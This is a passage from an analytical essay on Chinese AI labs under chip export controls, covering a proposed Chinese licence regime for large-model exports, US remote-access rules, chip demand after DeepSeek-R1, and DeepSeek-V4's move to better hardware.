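Chinese labs are also becoming less open. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models before release. A recovery in chip supply might strengthen this trend. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes Chinese support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints, including the shortage of compute. If this is right, labs with plenty of chips would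 have one less reason to release their weights.

Some methods also suit only certain hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* distinguishes better learning algorithms from optimisations for a particular set-up, which engineers must redo whenever the chips or the size of the model change. A lab that optimised its code for the H800 would have to redo part of that work for Blackwell chips, and more of it for Huawei's. The gains from such optimisations are also limited. V3's chips ran at about a third of their rated speed, so perfect software could at most have tripled it.

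The Chinese government may also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, but so far this is only a proposal. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says two ministries published the draft list on October 16 and that exports of such models "could be restricted". The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated November 20, still described the list as a proposal, although a temporary duty to register exports was already in force.

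The draft would require a licence, and parameters are only one of its tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under this rule if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of DeepSeek's.
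- It ranks among the world's ten best on some measure, such as overall performance, number of uses or training efficiency.

The parameter test strongly affects constrained labs, because mixture of experts adds parameters without adding much arithmetic. V4-Pro has four fifths of the parameters that would trigger the rule, but its training used only a tenth of the FLOP that would. The third test could even cover a small model if its training were unusually efficient. The licence would apply to weights and to unpublished techniques for training and inference, so it could slow the spread of efficient methods as well as finished models.

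But the proposal has large exceptions. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives labs a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. Foreigners could still use the models through apps and online services. The Straits Times adds that open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. The temporary registration has not stopped open releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration.

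The US government has also restricted access. According to KSAT, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but later lifted the restriction.

### Did demand for chips fall?

Demand for chips rose after R1's release in January 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended six days after the release to $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia's shares had plunged after the release, evidently because many investors feared that efficient models would reduce the demand for chips.

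DeepSeek's larger training runs and its reported plan to buy Huawei chips in bulk suggest that its own demand also grew. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes Chinese demand for compute as growing exponentially and predicts that the shortage will get worse.

This increase is consistent with rebound, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. American companies were already planning larger data centres before R1, and reasoning models and agents use far more tokens than earlier chatbots did. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to know how many chips these companies would have bought if the models had stayed expensive. The evidence does rule out the prediction that more efficient models would soon create a surplus of chips.

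Rising demand also makes recovery harder for a constrained lab. A delivery that would have met all its needs in 2023 might meet only a small part of them now.

### Partial relaxations

Nobody has yet observed a full recovery from a chip shortage in AI, so the claim about what happens afterwards is untested. Chinese labs have never been able to buy as many of the best chips as they wanted since the export controls began.

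Permission to sell chips to China doesn't guarantee supply. Washington reopened sales of the H20 and later approved the H200, but Beijing discouraged H20 purchases and held up H200 imports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects H200 sales to help China build better models, but notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require companies to buy domestic chips as well.

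Renting came closer to restoring supply, because it gave some labs access to Blackwell chips, but the American rule of November 2026 now restricts it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. That limit is little more than a third of the cluster that trained V3.

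Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It calculated that even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is also increasing production and its chips are improving faster.

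DeepSeek-V4 is the closest thing to a test of what a lab does when its hardware improves. Traces in its weights suggest that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips. If so, the company gave up some workarounds, such as the limit of four machines per token, but kept its general efficiency methods, such as small experts and a compressed cache, and used them to train a larger model on the better hardware.

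DeepSeek was still about as far behind the leaders with V4 as it had been with V3, judging by Amodei's estimate for V3 and CAISI's for V4-Pro. But the two estimates use different methods, and the leaders were adding chips the whole time. DeepSeek was also still short of compute, so V4 isn't evidence of what the company would do with all the chips it wanted.
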